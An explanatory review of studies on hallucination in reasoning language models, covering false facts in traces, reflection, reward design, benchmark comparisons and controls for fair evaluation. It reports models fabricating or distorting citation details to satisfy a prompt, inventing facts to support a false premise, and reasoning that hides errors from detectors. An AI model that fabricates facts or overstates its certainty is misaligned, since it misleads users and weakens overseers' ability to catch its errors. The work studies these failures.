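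### Checking every recalled fact

For their experiments on thinking mode, Gekhman and colleagues had already extracted the facts recalled in 100 Gemini 2.5 Flash traces for each question in SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions. They sent each fact to a separate model call with web search to judge whether it was true. They then compared traces in which every recalled fact was true with traces that contained at least one false fact, leaving out traces with no facts and those with facts that the checker couldn't settle.

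On SimpleQA Verified, reasoning traces with only true facts led to correct answers 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for traces with a false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. The checker was instructed to label a fact false if it found no evidence for it, so it may have mislabeled some obscure true facts. The researchers reviewed 20 of its labels and found no mistakes, but a sample that small could contain none even if 10% of all the labels were wrong.

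These gaps come from traces pooled across easy and hard questions. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in 80% of its attempts and a hard one in 10%, regardless of what its traces contain. If 20 of 100 traces for the easy question and 80 of 100 for the hard one include a false statement, the traces without one will lead to correct answers 66% of the time and the traces with one 24%. The gap is 42 points even though the false statements had no effect on accuracy.

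Gekhman and colleagues therefore also compared traces within each question. They used only questions with at least 10 traces containing a false fact and 10 clean traces, and dropped those on which both kinds were always right or always wrong. For each remaining question, they plotted the success rate of traces with a false fact against that of clean traces. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, so the effect was much smaller than the overall gaps suggest.

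Part of even this effect may be noise. A success rate based on as few as 10 clean traces is imprecise, and imprecision on that axis tends to flatten a fitted line. Yu and colleagues also object that the researchers observed the false facts rather than inserting them. Low confidence, for instance, could lead to both a false fact and a wrong answer.

Gekhman and colleagues then simulated a system that keeps only certain traces for each question. The table shows the expected percentage of correct answers.

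| Traces kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Those that recall facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Those that recall only true facts | 31.3 | 59.8 |

The simulation selects among traces for the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the gains. On SimpleQA Verified, about two thirds of the improvement came from choosing traces that recalled at least one fact. Removing traces with false facts added only 1.1 points.

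Such a system would make little sense in practice, because it needs a search engine to check the facts and could use that search engine to look up the answer instead. Gekhman and colleagues suggest using the result in training by rewarding traces whose intermediate facts are true.

### Errors in descriptions of images

Hallucinations in thinking and in answers are even more closely linked in models that reason about images. Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, asked R1-Onevision-7B to describe images in detail and measured hallucinations separately in its thinking and its answers. The correlation between the two rates was above 0.96, out of a maximum of 1.

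Such a high figure is not very surprising, because a confusing picture could cause errors in both the thinking and the answer. But Ma and colleagues also measured attention, the weight that a model gives to different parts of its input as it writes. Of the attention that the model gave to the image and the thinking while writing its answer, less than 4% went to the image. This fits with the answer copying errors from the thinking, though attention alone doesn't prove it.

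Reasoning steps in which the model moved by association beyond what the picture showed had about five times as many hallucinations as other steps. Ma and colleagues detected these steps from the model's internal uncertainty about the image, and in those steps they made the model less likely to choose words with weak visual support. In a smaller model, GRIT-3B, the share of descriptions that mentioned an object missing from the picture fell from 23.8% to 16.0%. This is better evidence of causation than the correlation because the researchers changed how the model reasoned, but it is not conclusive, since the method may also have directly affected the wording of the answers.

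### Planted claims and edited traces

Researchers can also plant the false statements themselves. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, put three false facts into each of 863 questions about the technical documents that define internet protocols. They kept a question only if the model's repeated answers agreed closely enough. This left 484 questions on which the model hallucinated and 92 on which it rejected the errors. The other third did not meet the standard for either group.

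In the cases that ended in a hallucination, the model corrected or rejected about three quarters of the planted facts, but it also made about five false claims of its own per trace. Lu and colleagues found traces in which the model recognised a planted error but then made up new facts to support the question's false premise. In one, it corrected itself on reflection, then added an unreasonable assumption and another false fact, and ended with a hallucinated answer.

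Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection can reinforce errors. Traces that correctly answered questions without planted facts contained 4.4 reflections on average. Traces that ended in a hallucination on such questions contained 9.3, but they also contained 43% more claims. Traces that ended in a hallucination after planted facts contained 7.1 reflections and repeated their key claims more often than the correct traces. Per claim, both hallucinated groups had about one and a half times as many reflections as the correct group.

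The counts also have a simpler explanation. An unsure model may reconsider more often and also be wrong more often, without the reconsidering causing the errors. The individual traces are more convincing, but they don't show how common the pattern is.

To test for causation, Lu and colleagues edited the traces and let the model continue from there. In traces that had led to hallucinations, the model accepted about 72% of the edits, but only 22.5% reversed the hallucination. Yu and colleagues note that the two percentages come from different totals, so dividing one by the other does not give the chance of recovery after an accepted edit. Earlier edits had more influence than later ones. Lu and colleagues also inserted false statements into traces that had led to correct answers. Some of these statements affected the answer, while the model dropped others as it continued.

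A statement in the trace can therefore change the answer, but correcting one error often doesn't fix the answer. The model may reject the correction, or accept it and make another mistake later.

### Rechecks that mostly confirm

A false statement early in a trace matters less if models often correct their own errors. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, had GPT-5 classify the reflective steps that four reasoning models wrote while solving maths problems. Some were "rethinks", in which the model changed its approach, and others were "rechecks", in which it checked an earlier result. In Qwen3-8B's traces, rechecks made up 40% to 58% of reflective steps. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

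Rechecks can be useful even if they rarely correct anything. If 95% of a model's intermediate results are right, a perfect checker will confirm 95% of them. Judging how good the rechecks are would also require knowing how many errors they missed, which the classification doesn't count. The share of corrective rechecks also varies. In a separate collection of about 10,000 rechecks on older competition problems, GPT-5 labelled roughly 30% as corrective.

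Long and colleagues also interrupted rechecks at the start by inserting an instruction to move on. Interrupting every recheck in three models lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points and shortened the traces by 11% to 13%. Interrupting only the rechecks that past cases suggested were unnecessary changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction. The few rechecks that find an error therefore seem worth keeping.

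All of this evidence comes from maths, where a model can redo a calculation, so it may not carry over to recalled facts.

### False statements that a model takes back

A model may withdraw a false statement before it answers, so counting every false sentence in its reasoning overstates how many false claims it presents as fact. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, examined six open models with up to 30 billion parameters and found that roughly 25% to 55% of the sentences in their reasoning contained a false fact. In the paper's illustration, a model places Mount Everest in Arizona, takes it back and still gives the right answer.

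But even a false statement that the model later withdraws can do harm if the trace is used in training. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer, so a correct answer makes all the text before it more likely, including any false statements. To measure this effect, Atmakuru and Goyal turned false statements from the traces into multiple-choice questions and tested the models at several points during training.

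After training had rewarded a trace, the models chose its false statement 4.8 percentage points more often on average. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.2 points. Withdrawing the statement made a difference of at most 0.2 points for any model. When one option was "None of the above", the models also became about 7 points less likely to choose it.

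Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that picking a false option from a list differs from stating it unprompted, but they found that the models' probability of generating the false statements also rose. A developer who checks only whether final answers are improving could miss this increase.

### Facts changed to fit a constraint

A model can also change a fact to satisfy an instruction. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for 10 well-known journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. The task was deliberately hard, because the best-known computer science papers often appear at conferences. The prompt required the model to fill in every citation field, including volume and page numbers, and did not allow "I don't know" as an answer. Twenty students then looked up the papers.

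Niimi compared each model at a higher and a lower reasoning setting. The lower setting was off for GPT-5.2 and the minimum for Gemini, which may still allow some reasoning. The table gives the number of records out of 250. The first row is what remains after subtracting the three kinds of error the paper reports.

| Record | GPT-5.2, off | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini, minimal | Gemini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
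| Real journal article | 31 | 163 | 53 | 123 |
| Real conference paper or preprint, listed as such | 187 | 33 | 165 | 65 |
| Real paper, falsely placed in a journal | 12 | 27 | 17 | 32 |
| No such paper | 20 | 27 | 15 | 30 |

With more reasoning, the models broke the journal-only rule in 13% to 26% of records instead of 66% to 75%, but they distorted more facts. In one case, a model attributed a NeurIPS conference paper to an IEEE journal and made up the volume, issue and page numbers. They fabricated more papers too, though GPT-5.2's increase of seven could be due to chance.

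With reasoning, GPT-5.2 replaced most of the violations with real journal articles. It listed 132 more of these, and 22 more records that were distorted or fabricated. Niimi describes this as a trade of honest violations for distortions that are harder to spot, but that covers only part of the change.

Reasoning increased the rate of distorted and fabricated records from 13% to 22% for GPT-5.2 and from 13% to 25% for Gemini. If any wrong detail counts as a hallucination, such as an incorrect page number, reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 44% to 34% but raised Gemini's from 37% to 51%.

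Niimi didn't inspect the traces and assumes, because the papers are widely cited, that the models had learned where they really appeared. Asking the models about each paper separately would test this. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) ran this kind of check on other reasoning tasks and found that models often get a fact wrong while reasoning but state it correctly when asked about it alone. The prompt may also have caused much of the distortion, because the models couldn't leave a field blank or return fewer papers instead of making things up.

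### Fewer errors that are harder to detect

Reasoning can also affect how easily other software finds the remaining errors. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) first tested this on multiple-choice questions. They treated a low probability for the model's chosen answer as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with and without step-by-step prompting. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options, so a lower value means more confidence. The detection score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

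| Questions | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Detection score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 90.5 to 97.7 | 24.0 to 6.6 | 86.0 to 77.4 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 90.2 to 95.0 | 26.3 to 13.5 | 79.8 to 74.7 |
| Academic and professional (MMLU) | 80.8 to 91.6 | 46.9 to 21.4 | 80.0 to 76.1 |

The model made fewer mistakes when it reasoned before answering, but the remaining mistakes were harder to tell apart from its correct answers. When it answers directly, the probabilities of the options reflect its uncertainty. Once it has written several steps that lead to option B, "B" is the likely continuation whether or not those steps are true. The probability of B then partly reflects how well the answer fits the reasoning, so it is a poorer guide to whether the answer is correct.

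Another possible reason is that reasoning corrects the errors the model was unsure about, which are the easiest to detect, and leaves the confident ones. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Cheng and colleagues also looked at wrong answers separately and found that a reasoning model from DeepSeek tended to give wrong answers low probabilities without step-by-step prompting and high probabilities with it.

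They then tested eight detectors on open-ended questions and news summaries, with four models, three step-by-step prompts and two ways of marking answers. Detection scores fell in 440 of 768 combinations, or 57%. About half would fall by chance if the prompts had no effect, so the overall result is modest. The count also doesn't measure the size of the falls.

Some detectors were affected more than others. One that prompts the model to check whether its own sentences are supported did worse in 68 of 96 combinations, while one that compares the meaning of several answers to the same question did worse in 48, no more than chance would produce. When a model gave the wrong title for Walter Matthau's first film, a staged prompt added claims of support from IMDb and Wikipedia and raised the model's stated certainty from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still produced the correct title, *The Kentuckian*,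 in 3 of 15 attempts, which suggests the model was less certain than stated.

A lower error rate can therefore leave more errors undetected. If a model makes 40 errors and a detector catches 80% of them, it misses 8. If reasoning cuts the errors to 30 but the detector catches only 65% of them, it misses 10 or 11.

Comparing several answers also worked best in Lu and colleagues' tests on long reasoning. Of seven detectors, the five that did not use repeated answers scored between 41% and 53% on detection, close to guessing or worse. The best detector, which sampled many answers and measured how much their meanings varied, scored 85%, but it could take up to two hours to check a text of about 1,000 tokens.

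## Comparisons of reasoning models with other models

In 2025, comparisons between separately trained models made headlines by suggesting that reasoning models hallucinate more. Such a comparison requires only two released models and a set of questions. But the models differ in many ways besides how much they reason, so it is hard to tell which difference explains a gap in their hallucination rates.

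### The reports that made the question public

In April 2025, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with a system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities and safety tests (OpenAI, 2025). On one of these tests, PersonQA, which asks for publicly available facts about people, o3 had a hallucination rate of 33%, about double the 16% of the older o1, and o4-mini had a rate of 48%.

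OpenAI also reported each model's accuracy but did not give the formula for the hallucination rate. The table is based on the assumption that both figures are shares of all questions, which would make the remainder abstentions. All numbers are percentages.

| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 25 |
| | o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 36 |
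| | o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 57 |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 | 48 |
| | o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| | o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 | 80 |

On PersonQA, o3 answered 29 more questions per 100 than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. With those results, o3 would beat o1 on a test that gave one point for each right answer and deducted less than about 0.7 points for each wrong one. The counts assume that the hallucination rate is a share of all questions. If it is a share of attempted answers, o1 attempted about 56% of the questions and o3 about 88%. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more accurate and more false ones. It had expected o4-mini to do worse, because smaller models have less knowledge.

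All three are reasoning models, so these figures can't show that reasoning causes hallucination. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, found the rise from 16% to 33% interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test, and as far as he could tell, the company had shared no further details about it.

DeepSeek had already reported that its reasoning model R1 was more accurate on SimpleQA than DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a conflict with OpenAI's findings, but o3 was also more accurate than o1 in both tests.

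The system cards of 2026 report large improvements, but they compare reasoning models with earlier reasoning models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of newer models on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI counted the responses that contained any factual error and those that repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both counts. The gains were especially large at very low reasoning settings, so longer reasoning is unlikely to explain the improvement.

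OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to error, so the rates don't apply to everyday use. The selection may also favour the new model if some of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol. But this selection effect probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because Artificial Analysis also found a large improvement on its own questions.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty, and that reducing hallucination was one of its core training objectives. A new reasoning model may therefore hallucinate less because its developer trained it specifically to.

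### Twelve pairs of models

Yao and colleagues looked at whether the effect depends on how a developer trains a model to reason. They compared 12 reasoning models with versions of the same models, or related models, that don't reason, using SimpleQA and 17,944 questions from TriviaQA. Some developers had trained their model on examples of long reasoning and then used reinforcement learning on problems in areas such as maths. Others had used reinforcement learning alone. The rest had used distillation, which meant training only on examples, usually traces from a stronger reasoning model.

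The table gives accuracy in per cent, without and then with reasoning.

| Training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23.8 to 28.5 | 76.8 to 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.8 to 6.7 | 61.1 to 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-9B and GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 to 4.5 | 48.2 to 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base and GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 to 9.0 | 68.1 to 70.8 |
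| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 to 1.8 | 45.4 to 15.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B and DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 to 5.9 | 54.5 to 34.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 to 5.9 | 64.1 to 58.5 |
| Distillation only | Qwen2.5-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 to 5.2 | 64.3 to 58.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 to 7.4 | 64.1 to 63.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 to 3.9 | 63.2 to 47.2 |
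| | Llama-3.3-70B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 to 16.9 | 74.1 to 75.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base and Qwen3-14B | 7.8 to 5.2 | 60.6 to 62.3 |

All four models trained with both methods gained accuracy on both tests. The three trained only by reinforcement learning lost accuracy on TriviaQA, by up to 30 points. All five distilled models had lower average accuracy across the two tests, though two gained a little on TriviaQA.

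However, the groups are not fully comparable, because their reasoning models were compared with different kinds of models. Eight of the nine comparisons with a base model (the raw model before any training to chat or reason) involve reinforcement learning alone or distillation. Of the four pairs that gained on both tests, only the GLM-4-Z1-32B pair includes a base model. Two others include finished chat models, and the fourth compares two modes of a single model, Qwen3-32B. The choice of comparison model could affect the results considerably. In both modes, Qwen3-32B scored lower on SimpleQA than the base version of the much smaller Qwen3-14B, so a comparison with its own base model might have shown a loss.

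Some of the SimpleQA gains are also tiny. GLM-4-Z1-32B gained 0.6 points, or about 26 questions, and DeepMath-Zero gained the same amount with reinforcement learning alone. The gains of 2 to 4 points on TriviaQA are too large to be due to chance, given the number of questions.

Yao and colleagues then examined wrong answers for two kinds of failure. In one, called flaw repetition, the model keeps returning to the same faulty idea in different words. When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero repeated variations of a false quotation and never reached an answer.

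In think-answer mismatch, the answer contradicts the reasoning. One distilled model decided that Freddie Keppard had founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band, and then answered Fred Hager. (The paper lists Keppard as correct, but the founder was Jelly Roll Morton, so the reasoning was wrong too.)

A judge found flaw repetition in about 6% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's wrong answers, 15% to 18% of DeepMath-Zero's and 10% to 18% of a distilled model's. Mismatches appeared in 1% to 5% of wrong answers. Even for DeepMath-Zero, more than three quarters of the wrong answers showed neither failure, so these two failures don't explain most of its errors.

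The study measures only accuracy, so MiMo-7B's sharp drop on TriviaQA could come from more false answers, more abstentions, more unfinished responses or a mix of these. Likewise, DeepSeek-R1's gain of 4.7 points on SimpleQA doesn't necessarily mean it gave fewer false answers.

Training may lower a model's accuracy by overwriting stored facts. Yao and colleagues tested this by measuring how much each model's weights had changed. The average change in GLM-4-Z1-32B was nearly 300 times that in DeepMath-Zero, yet GLM-4-Z1-32B gained accuracy while DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA. The size of the change therefore doesn't determine the loss, and DeepMath-Zero may still store many of the facts it no longer produces.

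Training also affected how well a model's consistency indicated its accuracy. The researchers asked each TriviaQA question ten times and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 14.6 to 12.0 points for GLM-4-Z1-32B, but grew by 4.2 points for DeepMath-Zero and by 7.3 for Qwen3-14B. A larger gap makes it harder to use agreement between answers to decide when a model should abstain.

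### Rewarding only the final answer

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, concluded that training models to reason makes them hallucinate much more. They compared six pairs of models on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and the Chinese-language HalluQA. For TruthfulQA and HalluQA, a judge decided whether each answer was truthful. For HaluEval, the model had to choose the correct answer from two options.

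The table gives the percentage of truthful answers or correct choices for some of the models tested. The last row shows the result of the paper's own training method.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
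| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with FSPO | 54.0 | 64.7 | 50.0 |

Li and Ng blame reinforcement learning, but four of the six reasoning models in their pairs were distilled from R1's traces instead. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, beat GPT-4o on all three tests.

The HaluEval scores are also strange. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%, although choosing between two answers at random should give about 50%. Lack of knowledge alone would not explain such a low score. Many of the model's responses may have contained no readable choice and been counted as errors, in which case the score partly measures failure to follow the format.

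DeepSeek-R1 did worse than V3 on all three of these tests, although Yao and colleagues found it more accurate on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describe the matter as an open debate. Differences in how tests score abstention could explain part of the disagreement. TruthfulQA counts a noncommittal reply as truthful, while SimpleQA accuracy gives no credit for one, so a model that answers more often can look worse on TruthfulQA and better on SimpleQA. Hu and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to abstain. Abstention can't easily explain R1's lower score on HaluEval, however, because that test has the model make a choice. Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval cases that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to false steps in R1's reasoning.

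They suspect that the cause is a reward that depends only on the final answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Such a reward ignores false statements in the reasoning. Li and Ng also argue that it makes training unstable. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p. The training signal is then some adjustment g with probability p, and zero otherwise. Its average is pg and its variance is

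p(1 − p)g²

This variance peaks at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as success becomes rare, contrary to Li and Ng's statement that it is extremely high when p is small. The variance divided by the square of the average, (1 − p) / p, does grow as p falls, from 1 at p = 0.5 to 99 at p = 0.01, so their point about instability holds in this relative sense.

Li and Ng add that a model which seldom succeeds must keep trying varied answers until one earns a reward, and that this variety raises the risk of hallucination. But Hu and colleagues cite several studies in which reinforcement learning made a model's output less varied. Li and Ng also point out that a model which always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training doesn't move it towards another answer. This explains why an existing error might survive training, but it doesn't explain why training would produce new errors.

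Their remedy, called FSPO, rewards true statements in the reasoning as well as correct answers. It uses questions that come with Wikipedia passages. A detection model scores each sentence of the reasoning 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. For N sentences with scores F₁ to F_N,

Reward = answer score + (F₁ + … + F_N) / N

FSPO also adjusts sentences individually within an attempt. When an attempt scores above the average for its question, training normally makes everything in it more likely, but FSPO makes any contradicted sentences less likely. When an attempt scores below average, FSPO still makes its supported sentences more likely.

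Li and Ng used FSPO to train three small models on 2,000 questions with passages and 8,000 maths problems. All three improved on every hallucination test, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on school maths also rose from 73.2% to 89.4%. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on the same data with ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding only answers, and it did worse on both HaluEval and maths than with FSPO. This comparison is better evidence than the six pairs because the starting model and the data stayed the same. It supports the view that the choice of reward affects hallucination, and that a model can learn to reason better while hallucinating less.

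The gains on HaluEval may be somewhat inflated, because its questions come from HotpotQA, which also supplied some of the training questions. The models trained with FSPO are much weaker at hard problems than the reasoning models they beat on hallucination tests. On a 2024 maths competition, the FSPO version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 20.0% of the problems, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 55.5%. Li and Ng did not test whether FSPO works as well on a strong reasoning model.

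### Questions about things that do not exist

*PhantomBench* avoids the ambiguity of accuracy by asking about invented things, for which abstaining is always right. It combines parts of real names into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and keeps only those that do not appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A response counts as a hallucination if it gives information about one of these things as if it existed.

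The table shows hallucination rates, in per cent, for four kinds of questions about invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it begin? | Where did it begin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9 | 67 | 43 | 59 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4 | 55 | 55 | 73 |
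| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 2 | 41 | 31 | 44 |

The two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and gpt-oss-20b, hallucinated more than most of the non-reasoning models, though less than Gemma 3 12B. They were good at recognising an invented term when asked directly whether it existed. But when a question assumed the term was real, they usually answered as if it were, even though they could have checked the premise before answering.

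Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also tended to abstain more often on real terms, so their low rates may come partly from general caution. The researchers checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 contained false information about something related.

The lower rates for gpt-oss-20b at medium effort cover only the responses that the model finished. It finished 80% of its responses about what a term meant, 51% of those about dates and 25% of those about places, and the rest ran past the length limit. Even if every unfinished response had ended in a hallucination, the rate for questions about meaning would be 53% at medium effort, compared with 55% at low effort. For dates and places, the unfinished responses could reverse the result. At high effort, the model finished so few responses that the study reports no rates.

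### What else changes along with reasoning

*Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a University of Hong Kong study by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese (20 general-purpose models, 15 reasoning models and 2 unified systems). The results seem to favour reasoning. GPT-5 with thinking ranked first for controlling hallucination, followed by GPT-5 in automatic mode and, close behind, the Claude 4 Opus models. Most models were better at faithfulness than at factuality. But on Vectara's newer leaderboard, which tests faithfulness in summaries, GPT-5 did much worse than the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A model's rank in either test reflects everything its developer did, including spending on data and computing power.

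Differences in the starting model can be easy to miss. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from a maths-specialised version of Qwen2.5, but Li and Ng compared the distilled model with the general chat version. These two models could differ in factual knowledge even if neither had learned to reason at length. Yao and colleagues, who trained no models, call for studies with stricter control over the training data and settings.

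Model size also affects hallucination, and larger models sometimes hallucinate more. In *PhantomBench*, Llama-3.3-70B gave a meaning for 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for Llama-3.1-8B. On questions about where invented events and other named things were located, the hallucination rate was 16% for Qwen3-14B and 43% for Qwen3-32B. The study did not test Qwen2.5-32B, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. It did test Qwen2.5-7B, but comparing R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with that model cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of a fourfold difference in size.

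Rewards during training can change both how well a model reasons and how often it answers. In *AbstentionBench*, the models trained to reason abstained less, but a developer can also reward abstention during that training.

A greater willingness to answer can hide a benefit of reasoning. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Learning to reason corrects 5 of the wrong answers, which on its own would lower the hallucination ratio from 30% to 25%. But the same training also makes the model answer 20 questions it used to decline, and it gets only 4 of them right. The new model has 49 correct answers, 41 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. Its hallucination ratio is 11 points higher than the old model's, even though reasoning reduced the ratio by 5 points.

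## What a fair comparison has to hold constant

To test whether a procedure's stages reduce hallucination, a tester has to compare it with something that lacks only the stages. Most designs hold only some of the other factors constant. The table gives a control for each of the main differences.

| What may differ | Control |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Withhold the baseline's least confident answers until both methods attempt the same number of questions |
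| Model calls | Give the baseline as many calls as the procedure makes, and combine its answers by vote |
| Access to evidence | Give both methods the same documents and search tools |
| Length of answer | Compare answers with equal numbers of claims, or count true and false claims separately |
| Judge | Have people label a sample from both methods without knowing which is which |
| Prompt wording | Use the same task description and the same invitation to abstain |
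| Training | Use the same weights, or train copies of one model on the same data |

### Equal coverage

Suppose we test a direct prompt and a staged procedure on the same 1,000 questions. With the direct prompt, the model answers 900 and gets 270 wrong, while with the staged procedure it answers 600 and gets 120 wrong. The hallucination ratio falls from 27% to 12% and the error rate among attempts falls from 30% to 20%, so the staged procedure looks better on both measures.

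But the tester could have limited the direct prompt to 600 answers too. Suppose the tester withholds the 300 direct answers with the lowest confidence scores, and 150 of those are wrong.

| | Attempted | Correct | Wrong | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, all answers | 900 | 630 | 270 | 30% |
| Direct, 300 withheld at random | 600 | 420 | 180 | 30% |
| Direct, 300 least confident withheld | 600 | 480 | 120 | 20% |
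| Staged procedure | 600 | 480 | 120 | 20% |

The last two rows are identical, so a confidence threshold could achieve the same result as the stages. If only 110 of the 300 withheld answers had been wrong, the direct prompt would have kept 160 errors, and the staged procedure would have had a real advantage of 40 fewer errors.

A risk–coverage curve shows this comparison at every level of coverage. The tester ranks the direct answers from most to least confident, works down the list, and plots the error rate among the answers kept so far against coverage. In this example, the error rate is 20% at 60% coverage and 30% at 90% coverage. If the confidence scores were useless, the curve would be flat at 30%. A staged procedure with no adjustable threshold is a single point on the same chart. If that point lies below the curve, the procedure makes fewer errors than direct answering at the same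 coverage. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of trading errors against rejected cases to work by Chow in 1970.

The result depends on how good the confidence scores are. Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to abstain, with withholding low-confidence answers from the same model before that training. They used three models and three sets of factual questions, and matched coverage each time. When they ranked answers by the probability the model gave its own words, only 59% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 84% for TruthRL. When they instead sampled several answers and measured how much their meanings differed, the share rose to 85%, so TruthRL no longer appeared better at choosing what to decline.

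TruthRL still had an advantage because its training had also improved the answers by about 5 net corrections per 100 questions attempted. Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models for accuracy alone and withheld the least confident answers afterwards. At matched coverage, this simpler method averaged an error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tests a staged procedure, but its main comparison lacks this control. In the first of three calls, the model lists the information it needs to answer a question. It then rates its confidence in each item and answers only if the average is at least 0.90. Şenol tested 11 models on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. With step-by-step prompting, the models had to answer every question, and their average hallucination ratio was 13.1%. With the staged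 procedure, they answered 87.6% of the questions, and the ratio was 8.9%.

The share of correct answers also fell, from 87% to about 79%, and Şenol counts 69% of the abstentions as lost value. Withholding the same number of step-by-step answers at random would have lowered the hallucination ratio to about 11.5%, so the procedure selects answers to withhold better than chance. But on a test that deducts points for errors, it scores higher only if the deduction is at least about twice the credit for a correct answer. Withholding the least confident eighth of the step-by-step answers might have worked just as well.

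### Equal numbers of model calls

A procedure that makes four calls should be compared with a vote among four independent answers from the same model, with a rule for abstaining when they disagree. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a single direct answer is wrong on 30, while a four-call procedure is wrong on 18 and declines 14. The tester then asks the model each question four times and accepts an answer only if at least three of the four agree. If this vote is also wrong on 18 and declines 14, the whole improvement came from the extra calls or the abstentions, and planning or checking added nothing. Requiring two, three or four matching answers also gives three points on a risk–coverage curve, so the tester can use the same samples to help match the coverage of the two methods.

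Mirzaei's *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) ran this kind of control on maths problems, using small Qwen models that had no option to abstain. It counted every token each method generated, including critiques and discarded drafts, and compared the method's accuracy with that of a vote that used the same number of tokens. No method was reliably better than the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. In 10 of them the method was reliably worse, and all 10 involved having the model inspect its own work.

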